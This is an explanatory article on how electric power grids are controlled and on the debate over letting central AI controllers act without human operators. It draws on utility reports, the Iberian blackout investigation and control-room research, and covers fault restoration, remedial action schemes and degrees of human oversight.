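# Central AI controllers in power systems: automation without operators and the problems of oversight

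## How power systems are monitored and controlled, and what operators do

An electric power system is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that brings electricity from generators to customers. Automatic equipment does much of the work of keeping it running, and operators in control rooms do the rest. Operators work in shifts for a utility or grid company, monitoring the network and ordering switching, changes in generation or cuts in load (electricity demand). Some engineers and vendors propose to hand part of the operators' work to artificial intelligence (AI) at a central controller, a computer system that receives data from a whole network or region and sends commands back to the equipment in it. The AI would detect faults and act on them, and operators would no longer make routine decisions. Other engineers would leave those decisions to operators,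 or would put the automation in devices out on the network, close to the equipment they control.

Transmission lines carry electricity in bulk over long distances at high voltage, which reduces the energy lost as heat. In North America they run at 230,000 to 765,000 volts, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the blackout of 2003. Substations near customers lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the power the rest of the way. Transmission lines form a mesh, so losing one may cut off no customers but still put a whole region at risk. Distribution lines have traditionally branched out from a substation like a tree, so a break in one usually cuts off only the customers beyond it. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes how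 small generators and batteries now make power flow both ways on distribution lines.

### Balance, limits and cascading outages

A power network itself stores almost no electricity, so generators must produce power at the instant customers use it. All the conventional generators in an interconnection (a region whose alternating-current lines join into one network) turn in step. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, treats each interconnection as a single large machine. Its speed is the frequency, which is normally 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The machine slows down when demand exceeds supply and speeds up when supply exceeds demand. Large swings in frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades. If frequency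 drops far enough, automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers to keep power flowing to the rest. *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development* (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021) puts the trigger for these disconnections above 59 hertz in North America, less than one hertz below normal.

Voltage has to stay within a band as well. Low voltage can damage motors, and if voltage falls past a certain point, it collapses uncontrollably. High voltage can break through insulation and arc. Reactive power, the energy that alternating current supplies to the electric and magnetic fields in equipment, holds voltage up. Heavily loaded lines carry reactive power only over short distances, so it has to come from nearby, whereas a generator anywhere in the interconnection can help with frequency.

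Each line also has limits on how much power it may carry. A thermal limit keeps the line from sagging too close to whatever is underneath, since current heats the metal and makes it stretch. A separate stability limit keeps distant generators from falling out of step after a disturbance, and on some lines it is the lower of the two. Power divides among all the available paths, with more of it taking those of lower impedance (opposition to alternating current), so operators cannot direct it down a chosen line. To relieve an overloaded line, they mostly raise the output of some generators and lower that of others.

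A cascading outage is a chain of equipment losses in which each causes the next. When a line trips, or disconnects automatically, the power it carried moves at once to neighbouring lines. If one of those overheats, sags into a tree and trips too, the remaining lines must carry even more. On 14 August 2003 a cascade cut power to 50 million people in an area that included Cleveland, Detroit, Toronto and New York. Dagle and Schoenwald describe how the network broke into electrical islands as lines tripped, and how islands short of generation then lost still more load.

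The main defence is the N-1 rule, which requires operators to run the network so that it could always survive the loss of its most important single generator or line. After any loss, operators have to work out what the worst next loss would be and prepare for it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported that operating policy gave them at most 30 minutes to do this.

### One short circuit, from relay to switching order

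When lightning strikes a transmission line, current can arc from the conductor to the steel tower. This is a fault, an electrical defect such as a short circuit or a broken conductor. The current will destroy equipment if it lasts.

A protection relay at each end of the line acts first. A modern relay is a small dedicated computer. It samples current and voltage many times per cycle, filters the samples, compares the result with settings that engineers chose in advance, and signals a circuit breaker to open. In *Maximizing Line Protection Reliability, Speed, and Sensitivity* (2016), Altuve, Zimmerman and Tziouvaras, all engineers at a relay manufacturer, put the typical decision time of high-speed relays at under one cycle (about 17 milliseconds), plus 4 to 6 milliseconds if the relay has to close a mechanical contact. Dagle and Schoenwald give about 5 milliseconds for most modern relays.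 On either figure, the breaker is slower than the relay. It needs a few cycles to interrupt the current, and the whole event is over in tens of milliseconds.

A relay can fail to trip during a real fault or trip when there is no fault. If either of two relays can open the breaker, missed faults become rarer but false trips become more common. Requiring both relays to signal a trip has the opposite effect. According to Altuve and colleagues, protection engineers have tended to favour tripping because a meshed network usually has another path for the power. That is changing as networks run closer to their limits, and some wide-area schemes now act only when two out of three relays signal a trip.

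Operators first learn of the open breaker through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects readings from substations and sends commands back to them. NERC reports that most SCADA systems query their measuring points one after another and complete a round every two to six seconds, so the readings are taken at slightly different times.

At the control centre, the readings enter the energy management system, the software a grid company uses to monitor and run a transmission network. Two of its programs inform the operator but do not issue commands. The first, the state estimator, computes the most likely condition of the whole network from many imperfect measurements. It can do this because the readings are related by the laws of circuits, which require, for example, that the power flowing into a substation also flow out. There are more readings than the calculation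 strictly needs, so the program searches for the set of voltages that best fits all of them. It can then fill in values where a meter has failed and flag readings that fit badly. The second program, contingency analysis, starts from that estimate, simulates the loss of one line or generator at a time, and lists the losses that would break a limit.

The lightning strike appears on the operator's alarm list as a few entries: an open breaker at each end of the line and perhaps an overload warning nearby. Cassiadoro and colleagues write that a major disturbance can produce hundreds or thousands of entries. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki, who directs a power-systems centre at a US national laboratory, puts an alarm flood at 1,000 alarms an hour. Kroposki describes the operator's response using the psychologist Gary Klein's model of rapid decisions. The operator recognises a resemblance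 to an earlier case, checks the idea with a study or simulation, and issues an instruction.

That instruction can change the output of generators, change which lines and equipment are in service, or adjust load. Cassiadoro and colleagues consider changing lines and equipment underused, because operators' usual tools do not calculate how a different arrangement of the network might help. In the lightning case, contingency analysis may have shown that losing a second line would overload a third, and the operator would then shift generation from one area to another. If the strike has cracked an insulator, the operator will also issue a switching order, a sequence of steps to disconnect the line and make it safe for repair. SCADA carries out some of the steps by remote command, and field staff do others by hand. Operators do this kind of switching daily, for planned maintenance as well as breakdowns.

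Distribution control rooms follow similar steps with different software. The EPRI Journal (2023), the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute, reports that many utilities have replaced one-line diagrams with a distribution management system, which gives them a digital view of the local network. These control rooms have a surplus of data. American utilities had installed 111 million smart meters by the end of 2021.

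Fault detection means finding and locating faults in the network, which the relay in this example did well. Failure detection is the separate task of noticing that a controller has taken a wrong action, missed an action or silently stopped. If a central controller had stopped a minute before the lightning struck, the relay would still have cleared the fault. But the controller would have raised no alarm, just as on a quiet day, and the operator would have learned that it had stopped only through failure detection.

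### Which decisions people never took

The table below gives typical figures for North America. They are based on Dagle and Schoenwald for relays, NERC for frequency control and data scans, and Cassiadoro and colleagues for the time operators have.

| Layer | Typical time | Where the decision falls | The operator's part today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays and breakers | Tens of milliseconds | Local | None; engineers choose the settings beforehand |
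| Generator governors (speed controls) | Start within seconds, steady the frequency within about a minute | Local | None |
| Central data scans | Every 2 to 6 seconds | Central | Reads the results |
| Automatic generation control | New calculation every few seconds; corrects frequency over 1 to 10 minutes | Central | Watches and may intervene |
| Operators' switching, generation changes and load cuts | About 5 to 30 minutes, sooner for the gravest limits | Central | Decides |
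| Planning and scheduling | Hours to days ahead | Central | Decides with planners, using study software |

People have never made the decisions in the first two rows in real time, because short circuits and the first drop in frequency after a large power station fails happen too fast for anyone to respond. Governors respond to that drop by measuring frequency at their own generator and adjusting its power in proportion. With a typical setting, a frequency error of 5 percent (3 hertz) would call for the generator's entire output. Both layers are local automation, meaning the devices act on measurements taken at or near their own location without waiting for a central command.

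Automatic generation control is central, and it too runs without approval of each command. Software at the control centre calculates how far its area is from meeting its obligations, a quantity called the area control error. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, the formula is

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, is the area's share of the duty to support frequency. NERC works through an area with a B of −50 that has agreed to import 300 megawatts. It is importing 310, and frequency stands at 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second adds 5, so the error is −5 megawatts: the area should generate 5 megawatts more. The software sends signals to selected generators to reduce such errors. This is a closed loop, an arrangement in which equipment carries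 out the controller's commands without a person approving them.

A central closed loop can also be very fast if engineers prepare it for particular events, as they do in remedial action schemes. Dagle and Schoenwald describe one on the lines between the Pacific Northwest and California. If a line trips while too much power is flowing south, the scheme cuts output at hydroelectric plants in the north and switches off aqueduct pumps in the south. It may also connect a giant resistor that absorbs 1,400 megawatts for about half a second, to keep the northern generators from speeding up too much. Engineers have to study each triggering event beforehand and match it to a response. This is difficult because the list of events is long and every entry involves uncertainty.

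Outside such schemes, local control is fast but lacks a wide view, while central control has that view but is "generally slow, open loop, and involve[s] humans", as Dagle and Schoenwald put it. They expect networked sensors with synchronised clocks to make wide-area control possible at time scales from under a second to tens of seconds. They think it will be harder to design controls that still respond appropriately in unprecedented conditions, including a communications failure. Today's layered control copes with such a failure fairly well. If the links used for frequency control failed, power stations would keep to their last instructions and governors would continue sharing the adjustments, though the risk would grow with time.

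The dispute over AI is therefore mostly about the fifth row of the table. Cassiadoro and colleagues list the time allowed for these actions, which is five minutes for severe frequency deviations and thirty for certain voltage limits, while the most serious limits require immediate action. In five minutes a computer can run many simulations, but a person with several hundred new alarms may spend all that time finding out what happened. This row is already partly automated, since some utilities let software restore supply on distribution lines after a fault, but operators normally still make the decisions on the transmission network.

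### Routine and exceptional decisions

Proposals to automate operators' work usually start with routine decisions, which are made often and in situations where the utility knows in advance what to expect and what the accepted response is. A decision is exceptional if it is rare, the situation is unclear, or there is no accepted response.

Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that several tasks operators perform all the time could seriously damage reliability if done badly, and that boredom makes errors more likely. They consider repetitive tasks good candidates for at least partial automation, with its reliability monitored. They also describe tasks so rare that an operator may go a whole career without performing them but must still be ready to. Not everyone wants to start by automating repetitive tasks; Kroposki's list of future control-room functions includes "automation especially in emergency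 condition".

The definition is harder to apply to the line that lightning struck. Once the breaker has opened, the arc often dies out, and the usual next step is to close the breaker again, which engineers call reclosure. On many overhead lines, a relay does this automatically the first time. If that attempt fails, or if the relay has no such setting, an operator decides whether to reclose the breaker. This decision looks routine because it often comes up during storms, the readings are familiar, and the accepted response is to restore the line.

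Closing a breaker could kill a repair crew working on the line, and the current and voltage readings beforehand may look the same whether or not a crew is there. The operator has to rely on a work permit, a phone call or a radio message, which in a storm may be out of date. When a utility can foresee the danger, it can handle it by rule. It blocks the breaker before the crew starts work, and no person or machine may close the breaker while the block is on. Reclosing stays routine as long as the block is reliable. But if a crew has moved to another stretch of line or has not reported back, there may be no block where it is working. The decision to close the breaker is then exceptional, even though the command is the same one the operator gave an hour earlier on a different line.

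Whether a decision is routine depends on the circumstances as well as the type of command. A controller can safely treat reclosure as routine only if it receives the information that would show when it isn't. At present, much of that information may never reach a computer in usable form. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that operators typically judge the risk to staff and the public without risk-assessment software.

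### In, on and out of the loop

How much say a person keeps is a separate matter from how routine the decision is. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four arrangements for AI in critical infrastructure:

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each action before it happens.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene.
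- **Human out of the loop:** no person has a part in the single decision.
- **Human in command:** people set the goals and limits only, and the machine decides within them.

All but the first are closed loops. In the lightning example, the relay works with the human out of the loop. The operator is on the loop in automatic generation control and in the loop for the switching order. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish most sharply between "in" and "on", because the approval of a person in the loop is part of the decision, while a person on the loop can only override a decision the machine has already made.

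They would leave the fastest balancing tasks to machines alone and put a person on the loop for steady-state operation. For restoring service and reconfiguring the network, they would keep a person in the loop, because an error there can do great physical or social harm. They therefore oppose giving a central AI controller sole charge of the decisions its supporters most want to automate. Their argument is based on regulation, technical standards and research on crises, and they did not test the four arrangements against one another in a control room.

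A human on the loop also needs time to intervene. An operator can stop a ten-minute process halfway, but a relay acts so fast that the operator can only read afterwards what it did. Human in command avoids this difficulty because the person decides in advance, and it can be combined with any of the other three arrangements. The remedial action scheme on the Pacific lines combines it with a human out of the loop. Engineers decided long beforehand which power stations and pumps to cut, and when a line trips, the scheme cuts them without anyone's approval.

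## The case for a central AI controller that decides without operators

Yingchen Zhang, a researcher at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, told the trade publication Utility Dive that researchers want AI to make decisions on the transmission network "from end to end", with operators "out of the loop". Zhang added that this would take time and trials because one wrong decision could black out a whole system.

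The argument for that goal has five premises:

1. Routine decisions are becoming too many and too fast for people.
2. Only a central view shows how an action in one place affects the rest of the network.
3. Software is consistent and does not tire (contested).
4. Experienced operators are scarce.
5. The controller can hand exceptional cases to a person (contested).

If all five premises are true, people should leave routine decisions to the controller. Few of the engineers and companies quoted below accept all five, and some who accept a premise reject the conclusion.

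### Who holds the premises

The premise about speed has the widest support. In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, a US national laboratory report, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) write that decarbonisation is making networks harder to manage, and that operators receive more data and have less time to respond. Chen and colleagues do not think current technologies will be enough, but they also want people to check the AI's output and stay engaged.

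A supporter of full automation would answer that checking is the bottleneck. At 1,000 alarms an hour, the rate Kroposki gives for an alarm flood, a new one arrives every 3.6 seconds. If only one in ten called for an action, an operator approving each action would have 36 seconds to understand the situation, judge the proposal and reply. Removing the approval step would eliminate this time limit, which better advice doesn't change.

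Joshua Wong, then chief executive of the grid software company Opus One Solutions, argued for a central view of the grid. Wong told Utility Dive that machine learning would help most by teaching an algorithm "how the voltage here affects the voltage there". Because power spreads over every available path, an action that relieves one line can overload another far away, and a device that measures only its own line can't detect this. A central controller needs a model of the whole network, but the model doesn't have to be learned from data. Wong's own company mostly used the network's physical equations to calculate how one part affects another.

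Grid companies argue that automation makes control more consistent. ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of Texas's electricity load, expects AI-driven automation to reduce manual errors and improve real-time control, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). This is reasonable up to a point, because a program runs the same calculation at any hour, but it also repeats its mistakes. ERCOT traced most anomalies in its real-time market prices to wrong input data in the program that sets generators' output, and says that some of these problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

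Kibaek Kim of Argonne National Laboratory told Utility Dive that researchers did not fully understand the mathematics of neural networks, and that an algorithm could respond incorrectly to something unknown. ERCOT adds that engineers have to keep retuning the models as the power grid changes. A learned controller may therefore be consistent from minute to minute but behave differently after an update.

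There is little evidence here of a shortage of operators. ERCOT mentions "workforce constraints" once, in a list of pressures on the industry, and gives no numbers. It is more specific about its shortage of staff who are ready to build and use machine-learning tools. A utility that automated its control room would need fewer people on shift but more of these specialists, who may be no easier to hire.

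The last premise rests on a division of labour in which the controller handles frequent events and people handle rare ones. Matt Schnugg, a vice-president at the equipment maker GE's software business, told Utility Dive that machine learning helps most with events that have happened often before, and less with "Black Swan events without a data pattern". He was explaining where the technology is useful and did not propose a handover between controller and people, though this division seems a natural extension of his point.

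A handover works only if the controller detects that a case is exceptional and the person then has time to act. For example, a controller that has no data on where the repair crew is has no basis for handing over the decision to reclose a line. Kim's worry about unknown conditions is similar, because a controller won't hand over a new situation that it misclassifies as familiar.

### Restoring supply on distribution lines

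For decades, operators used radios and remote switches to restore supply after faults on distribution lines. Some utilities now have software do this work, a method called fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR).

The steps below follow Oracle's documentation for its central control software, *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)*, and Apostolov's *FLISR Applications for the Protection of Distribution Systems*. Suppose a line leaves a substation and runs through four sections with 500 customers each, and a falling tree breaks a conductor in the second section.

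1. **Lockout.** The breaker at the substation opens, tries to reclose and then stays open. All 2,000 customers lose power. The software waits for this lockout signal, since a fault that clears by itself needs no switching.
2. **Location.** Sensors along the line report whether fault current passed them. The sensor between the first and second sections saw it and the next sensor did not, so the fault lies in the second section.
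3. **Capacity check.** The software calculates whether a neighbouring line could carry the third and fourth sections as well as its own customers. It uses the loads from just before the trip, because the dead line now carries no current to measure.
4. **Isolation.** Remote-controlled switches open on both sides of the second section.
5. **Restoration.** The substation breaker closes and supplies the first section. A tie switch, which normally stays open between two lines, closes and supplies the third and fourth sections from the neighbour.

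Only the 500 customers in the second section then have to wait for a repair crew. Apostolov writes that FLISR often shortens outages from hours to seconds. The software uses a map of the network, fixed rules and a standard power-flow calculation, and none of the steps requires a learned model. A utility can have it carry out the plan at once or only after an operator approves the switching.

In December 2014, the US Department of Energy published an evaluation that compared fully automatic switching with switching that an operator started and checked, using a year of fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) operations at five utilities. At best, FLISR reduced the number of customers interrupted by 45 percent and the total minutes of interruption by 51 percent. Fully automatic switching typically did better than the operator-checked kind. These figures are twelve years old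 and depend on estimates of what would have happened without FLISR. More recently, engineers at Huntsville Utilities in Alabama, a nearby army base and a relay manufacturer (Smith, Dean and colleagues) described a scheme that can locate several faults at once.

The measured effect of waiting for an operator's approval depends on which interruptions the utility counts. American utilities commonly leave out interruptions shorter than about five minutes when they count customers interrupted. Suppose the line with the fallen tree takes two hours to repair, automatic switching takes one minute, and switching with an operator's approval takes ten.

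| Arrangement | Customers counted as interrupted | Customer-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| No switching until the repair | 2,000 | 240,000 |
| FLISR with operator approval | 2,000 | 75,000 |
| Fully automatic FLISR | 500 | 61,500 |

In this example, remote switches and a plan account for most of the minutes saved, and removing the operator saves few more. But the count of customers interrupted improves only when the operator is removed, because the operator adds nine minutes, which puts the outages of 1,500 customers over the threshold. A utility whose regulator judges it by that count has a strong reason to automate fully, even though those customers would hardly notice the difference between a one-minute outage and a ten-minute one.

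The case is stronger during storms. If 50 lines lock out together and an operator spends two minutes on each plan, the last plan waits 100 minutes for approval. The argument about speed is most convincing here because decisions are frequent, there is an accepted response, and the queue grows when customers most need help. A mistake also does limited damage compared with one on the transmission network. It might overload a neighbouring line and cut off a few thousand customers, although closing a switch onto a line where people are working can kill them.

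### Centralised remedial action schemes

Remedial action schemes on transmission networks, like the one on the Pacific lines, also act without an operator. A centralised scheme gathers measurements from many substations at one controller, which can then choose among responses across a whole region.

Suppose two parallel lines each carry 1,000 megawatts from a group of remote power stations to a city, and each can safely carry 1,400. If one trips and there is no other path, the other must suddenly carry 2,000. The operators could prevent this overload by never sending more than 1,400 megawatts over the pair, but then they would leave 600 megawatts of capacity unused at all times to guard against an event that may happen once a year. A remedial action scheme lets them use that capacity and responds automatically if a line trips.

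Engineers simulate the loss of each line in advance, at many levels of flow, and record how much generation the scheme would have to cut in each case. During normal operation the controller reads the actual flows, looks up the matching entry and selects particular generators to cut, which engineers call arming the scheme. At a flow of 2,000 megawatts it would arm at least 600 megawatts of generation. When signals from the breakers show that a line has opened, the controller sends trip commands to the armed generators. It can act in a fraction of a second because it has nothing left to calculate.

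An engineer can read every entry in the table and test it before the scheme goes into service, which is the main difference from a learned controller. Supporters want something more flexible because engineers can't study every combination of losses. A network with 1,000 lines and generators has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs, and each pair may need a different response at each level of flow. A learned controller could in principle choose a sensible response to a combination that nobody had listed, but nobody would have checked that response in advance.

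### Where AI has acted on a real network

FLISR and remedial action schemes show that a utility can remove the operator from a decision. Both follow rules that people chose, so neither is evidence that AI can take the operator's place. There is much less evidence of learned software issuing commands to real equipment, and the examples are small.

Utility Dive described a Colorado trial in which the electricity cooperative Holy Cross Energy and the company Helia Technologies connected a controller to batteries and other devices in four houses. The controller learned how much each battery could actually charge and discharge, instead of relying on the manufacturer's rating, so that the houses could support the local network. A wrong command would have affected a few households. A second Colorado cooperative, United Power, tried an algorithm that forecast the best use of its energy storage three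 days ahead. The trial succeeded, but people have plenty of time to review a three-day forecast.

Duke Energy, a large American utility, was at that time running some of its remote switches with "scripted algorithms and processes" under human supervision. It had announced plans to develop and deploy AI within three to five years to automate outage management and power flow more fully. The transmission results in the same article, including a neural network that responded 12 times faster than operators, came from simulations.

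ERCOT, which wants to use more AI, describes its tools and plans in a more recent white paper. Its machine-learning tools in service forecast how much charge the batteries on its network hold and how much electricity large, flexible customers will use, from two hours to a week ahead. It was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. It proposes language models for the control room that would interpret the state of the network and recommend actions in an emergency, such as cutting load. All of these tools inform a person. ERCOT also hopes that machine learning will speed up the calculation that finds the cheapest secure way to run the network, because its slowness now limits how many cases ERCOT can study in real time. The paper lists no learned controller that sends commands in a closed loop.

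### Manual and automatic control in the Iberian blackout

Supporters of automation can point to the blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds. A panel of 49 experts from European regulators and grid companies investigated. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing for the association of European grid companies, calls it the first blackout in Europe caused by voltage that was too high.

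*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why reducing the flow on a transmission line tends to raise the voltage. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current. The voltage stays roughly constant, but the current varies a great deal. When the current halves, the line consumes only a quarter as much reactive power but still produces about the same amount, and the surplus pushes the voltage up.

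Two bouts of oscillation, in which voltage, frequency and power swung back and forth, disturbed the network in the half hour before the collapse. Operators reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. These steps stopped the oscillations, and each of them also raised the voltage. It was still within limits at 12:32, when the final sequence began. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Bialek give the times:

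| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts; smaller ones lose another 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
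| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last connection to France opens |

Each time a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the flow on the lines fell. Both effects raised the voltage further, which tripped more plants.

The panel's findings on manual control favour automation. Operators in Spain switched shunt reactors by hand. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. In France, according to Bialek, about half the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly. The operators in Spain also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the network needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine.

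Much of the automatic equipment also performed badly. Wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, as the rules required, so when their output fell, they absorbed less even though the voltage was rising. Several large conventional power stations, whose automatic regulators should have held the voltage down, absorbed less reactive power than the grid company had asked for. Some plants had protection settings below the required limits and disconnected too early. When these disconnections began, transmission voltages in Spain were still under the legal maximum of 435 kilovolts.

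Automatic load cuts, triggered by low frequency, then made the overvoltage worse. The disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power, and losing them also reduced the flow on the lines. The scheme worked as its designers intended, but they had not planned for this danger. Bialek notes that blocking the load cuts would not have prevented the blackout.

The Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, blames the generators. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that reactors and capacitors are static devices, so they cannot replace the continuous control that power stations must provide to the network. After the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) cited simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen if conventional plants absorbed more reactive power. The company has an obvious interest in blaming the generators, but the panel also listed poor voltage control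 by those plants among the main causes. Red Eléctrica's account and the finding about reactors both point to a lack of fast automatic control.

No operator could have studied and approved a plan in the 19 seconds between the Granada transformer and the Badajoz trips, which supports the premise about speed. It offers much less support for a central AI controller. Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, and that generators should respond to voltage wherever possible. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes the reactor advice more cautiously, as a call to analyse the options and consider a common European approach. According to the panel's briefing, solutions are already technically feasible. A reactor that connects when the voltage at its own substation passes a set level needs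 neither a central controller nor a learned model.

A central AI controller might still have helped earlier in the half hour. It could have weighed the benefit of reconnecting ten lines against the rise in voltage, and begun to reconnect reactors before the first plants tripped. But it would have needed data that the control room lacked. Small rooftop solar systems were disconnecting as the voltage rose, largely unseen by the grid companies. The controller would also have had no similar European blackout to learn from, so by Schnugg's rule this was a case for a person. If the controller had detected the danger only when the Granada transformer tripped, that person would have had 22 seconds to act before Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.

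## The case for keeping the operator's decision

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC, the North American standards body, called for the operator to have the final input on any action that AI generates. It also warned designers not to treat "humans as hazards", meaning as a source of error to remove. Cyber agencies from several countries have since taken a similar position in joint guidance.

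NERC distinguishes three modes of using AI: active control, co-pilot and decision support. If lightning took out a transmission line, a system in active control would shift generation from one area to another by itself. A co-pilot would draft the instructions for the operator to approve. Decision support would only show the operator which second loss would now be most serious. The operator can easily have the final input in the last two modes. In active control, that input can only be a chance to override the system, unless the operator has set limits in advance.

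One of NERC's reasons is that rare situations leave little data to learn from. Operators may never have seen them either, so the argument must be that a person can reason about them from general knowledge of the equipment, while a learned model depends on its examples. NERC also points to context that is missing from the data. An example is the repair crew that has moved to a stretch of line with no block on it.

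NERC still worries that operators who approve one sound proposal after another may end up pressing "OK" out of habit, which is in some tension with its recommendation. This risk is a reason to design the approval step carefully, but it is also the best argument against relying on that step.

### What operators contribute

In *High Reliability Management*, Schulman and Roe studied the control room of the California ISO (Independent System Operator), which runs the grid for most of the state, from the electricity crisis of 2001 until 2006. In their account, operators keep the network within a band of acceptable performance, and their methods depend on how fast conditions are changing and how many options they have left. On a calm day with spare generation, they rely mainly on reserves. When conditions change quickly but options remain, they improvise a solution at the last moment from whatever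 is available. When conditions change quickly and the options have run out, they have to stabilize the system itself, for example by ordering load cuts.

A controller trained on such a control room's records would have seen mostly calm days and could not easily practise on days that were not calm. Schulman (2015) notes in *Transitioning to Autonomy* that organisations of this kind have few opportunities for trial and error because the public has little tolerance for failure. Kroposki wants more automation in emergencies but still lists deference to expertise and a reluctance to simplify among the principles of reliable grid operation.

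At TenneT, the grid company for the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, the most common problem is congestion, when the flow on a line or transformer approaches its limit. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes how operators there can respond. They can rearrange the connections inside substations to reroute power. They can have producers cut output, which costs money and takes time because TenneT has to talk to each company. They can also wait if they expect prices or the weather to remove the problem.

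Operators can also accept some risk of an overload. Under the N-1 rule, two parallel lines should together carry only half of their combined capacity. Koster reports that operators sometimes let the flow reach 120 percent of this secure level, or 60 percent of the combined capacity. If one line then failed, the other would be 20 percent over its limit. Operators allow more on overhead lines, which the air cools, than on underground cables.

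Software could calculate how hot the line would get, but there is no standard answer to whether the money saved justifies the risk of an hour's exposure. Operators also have legal powers that change with the state of the network. In normal conditions they need a producer's agreement to change its output, but in an emergency they can order the change without consent. A grid company that handed these decisions to a controller would also be giving it this emergency power.

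### Why distribution operators resisted automation

Cassiadoro and colleagues note that control-room staff are traditionally hesitant to accept new tools and automation. To find out why, von Meier interviewed 71 people, mostly operators and engineers, at five American utilities and one German one for *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation* (2002).

The engineers wanted speed, precision, more information and more control, because each offers more ways to improve efficiency. The operators, who wanted to get through a shift without an incident, saw drawbacks in all four. Fast switching leaves less time to notice a mistake. A precise reading may still be wrong, and extra data can obscure the overall picture. Being able to control something also brings pressure to do so. One supervisor recalled that in the first year of remote control, head office kept phoning to tell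 staff to relieve this switch or that one. In the second year, the supervisor told staff to ignore the calls.

*Situation awareness and automation in the electric grid control room* (2015), based on interviews with distribution operators in Vermont, found that awareness of the network's current state contributed greatly to successful control-room work.

The operators von Meier studied cared most about safety. On every shift in the study, at least one operator had witnessed or been partly responsible for a death or severe injury. When field crews worked the switches on telephoned orders, a second person reviewed each step. Remote control removed that person, and operators had to trust a screen to show whether a switch was open. One operator told von Meier that during a switching error "my fingers were faster than my mind". At another utility, someone was still sending staff to work a switch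 by hand three years after remote control arrived.

Operators objected more strongly to expert systems, an earlier form of AI that either recommended switching or carried it out. A broken conductor may be jumping on the ground with too little fault current to trip a breaker, so the computer cannot detect it. A crew may have repaired a line with thinner wire because the right size ran out, without anyone updating the database. One operator estimated that such databases were at most 85 percent accurate. Another imagined wanting to test a circuit while a van with six children in it was under the line. Operators also expected to lose the skills they would need if the computer failed.

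Some of this evidence is weak. One operator described how a colleague saved thousands of customers from an outage by switching in two transformer banks against the rules, which a computer would have rejected as too risky. But people are more likely to retell the gambles that worked. Von Meier also found many of the interviewees through other interviewees, and did not rigorously measure how well the automation performed. In later figures from the US Department of Energy, fully automatic restoration typically did better than restoration checked by an operator, which suggests that the operators undervalued speed. However, those figures count interruptions and don't measure the risk of killing someone, which the operators feared most.

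Von Meier's central finding, that engineers and operators disagreed about what counts as evidence that a device is safe, is harder to dismiss. An engineer would cite a remote switch's specifications and test record, while an operator would ask what happens if the switch closes and the screen shows it as open. The operator would not trust the switch until it had worked for some time in the conditions where it would be used. A long period in which the controller only gives advice might settle this disagreement where better figures on failure rates would not, because it would produce the kind of evidence operators accept.

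Some of what operators know can be programmed. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators at European grid companies possible network arrangements and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into rules for software, such as limits on voltage and on the number of switching actions, and a requirement to coordinate with neighbouring networks. Each rule leaves operators one less reason to refuse a proposal. The need for the exercise also shows how much earlier software had left out. But no such rule would protect the children in the van unless the computer could detect the van.

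### Bounded autonomy

There are many options between having operators approve every action and having them approve none. Prostejovsky, Brosinsky and colleagues (2019), in *The Future Role of Human Operators in Highly Automated Electric Power Systems*, ask whether safe operation will still need human guidance as networks become faster and more complex. They look for the operating states in which it will, and recommend how to design tools that support operators in those states. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* describes operators becoming continuous planners while automation handles more of the real-time work, so operators would still make decisions, but earlier.

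Under what Sharma and Pursiainen call bounded autonomy, the system handles only the fastest tasks alone, including stopping cascading failures. For these tasks, it must stay within fixed safety limits and have a simpler fallback control that takes over if it fails. A person must still approve restoring service.

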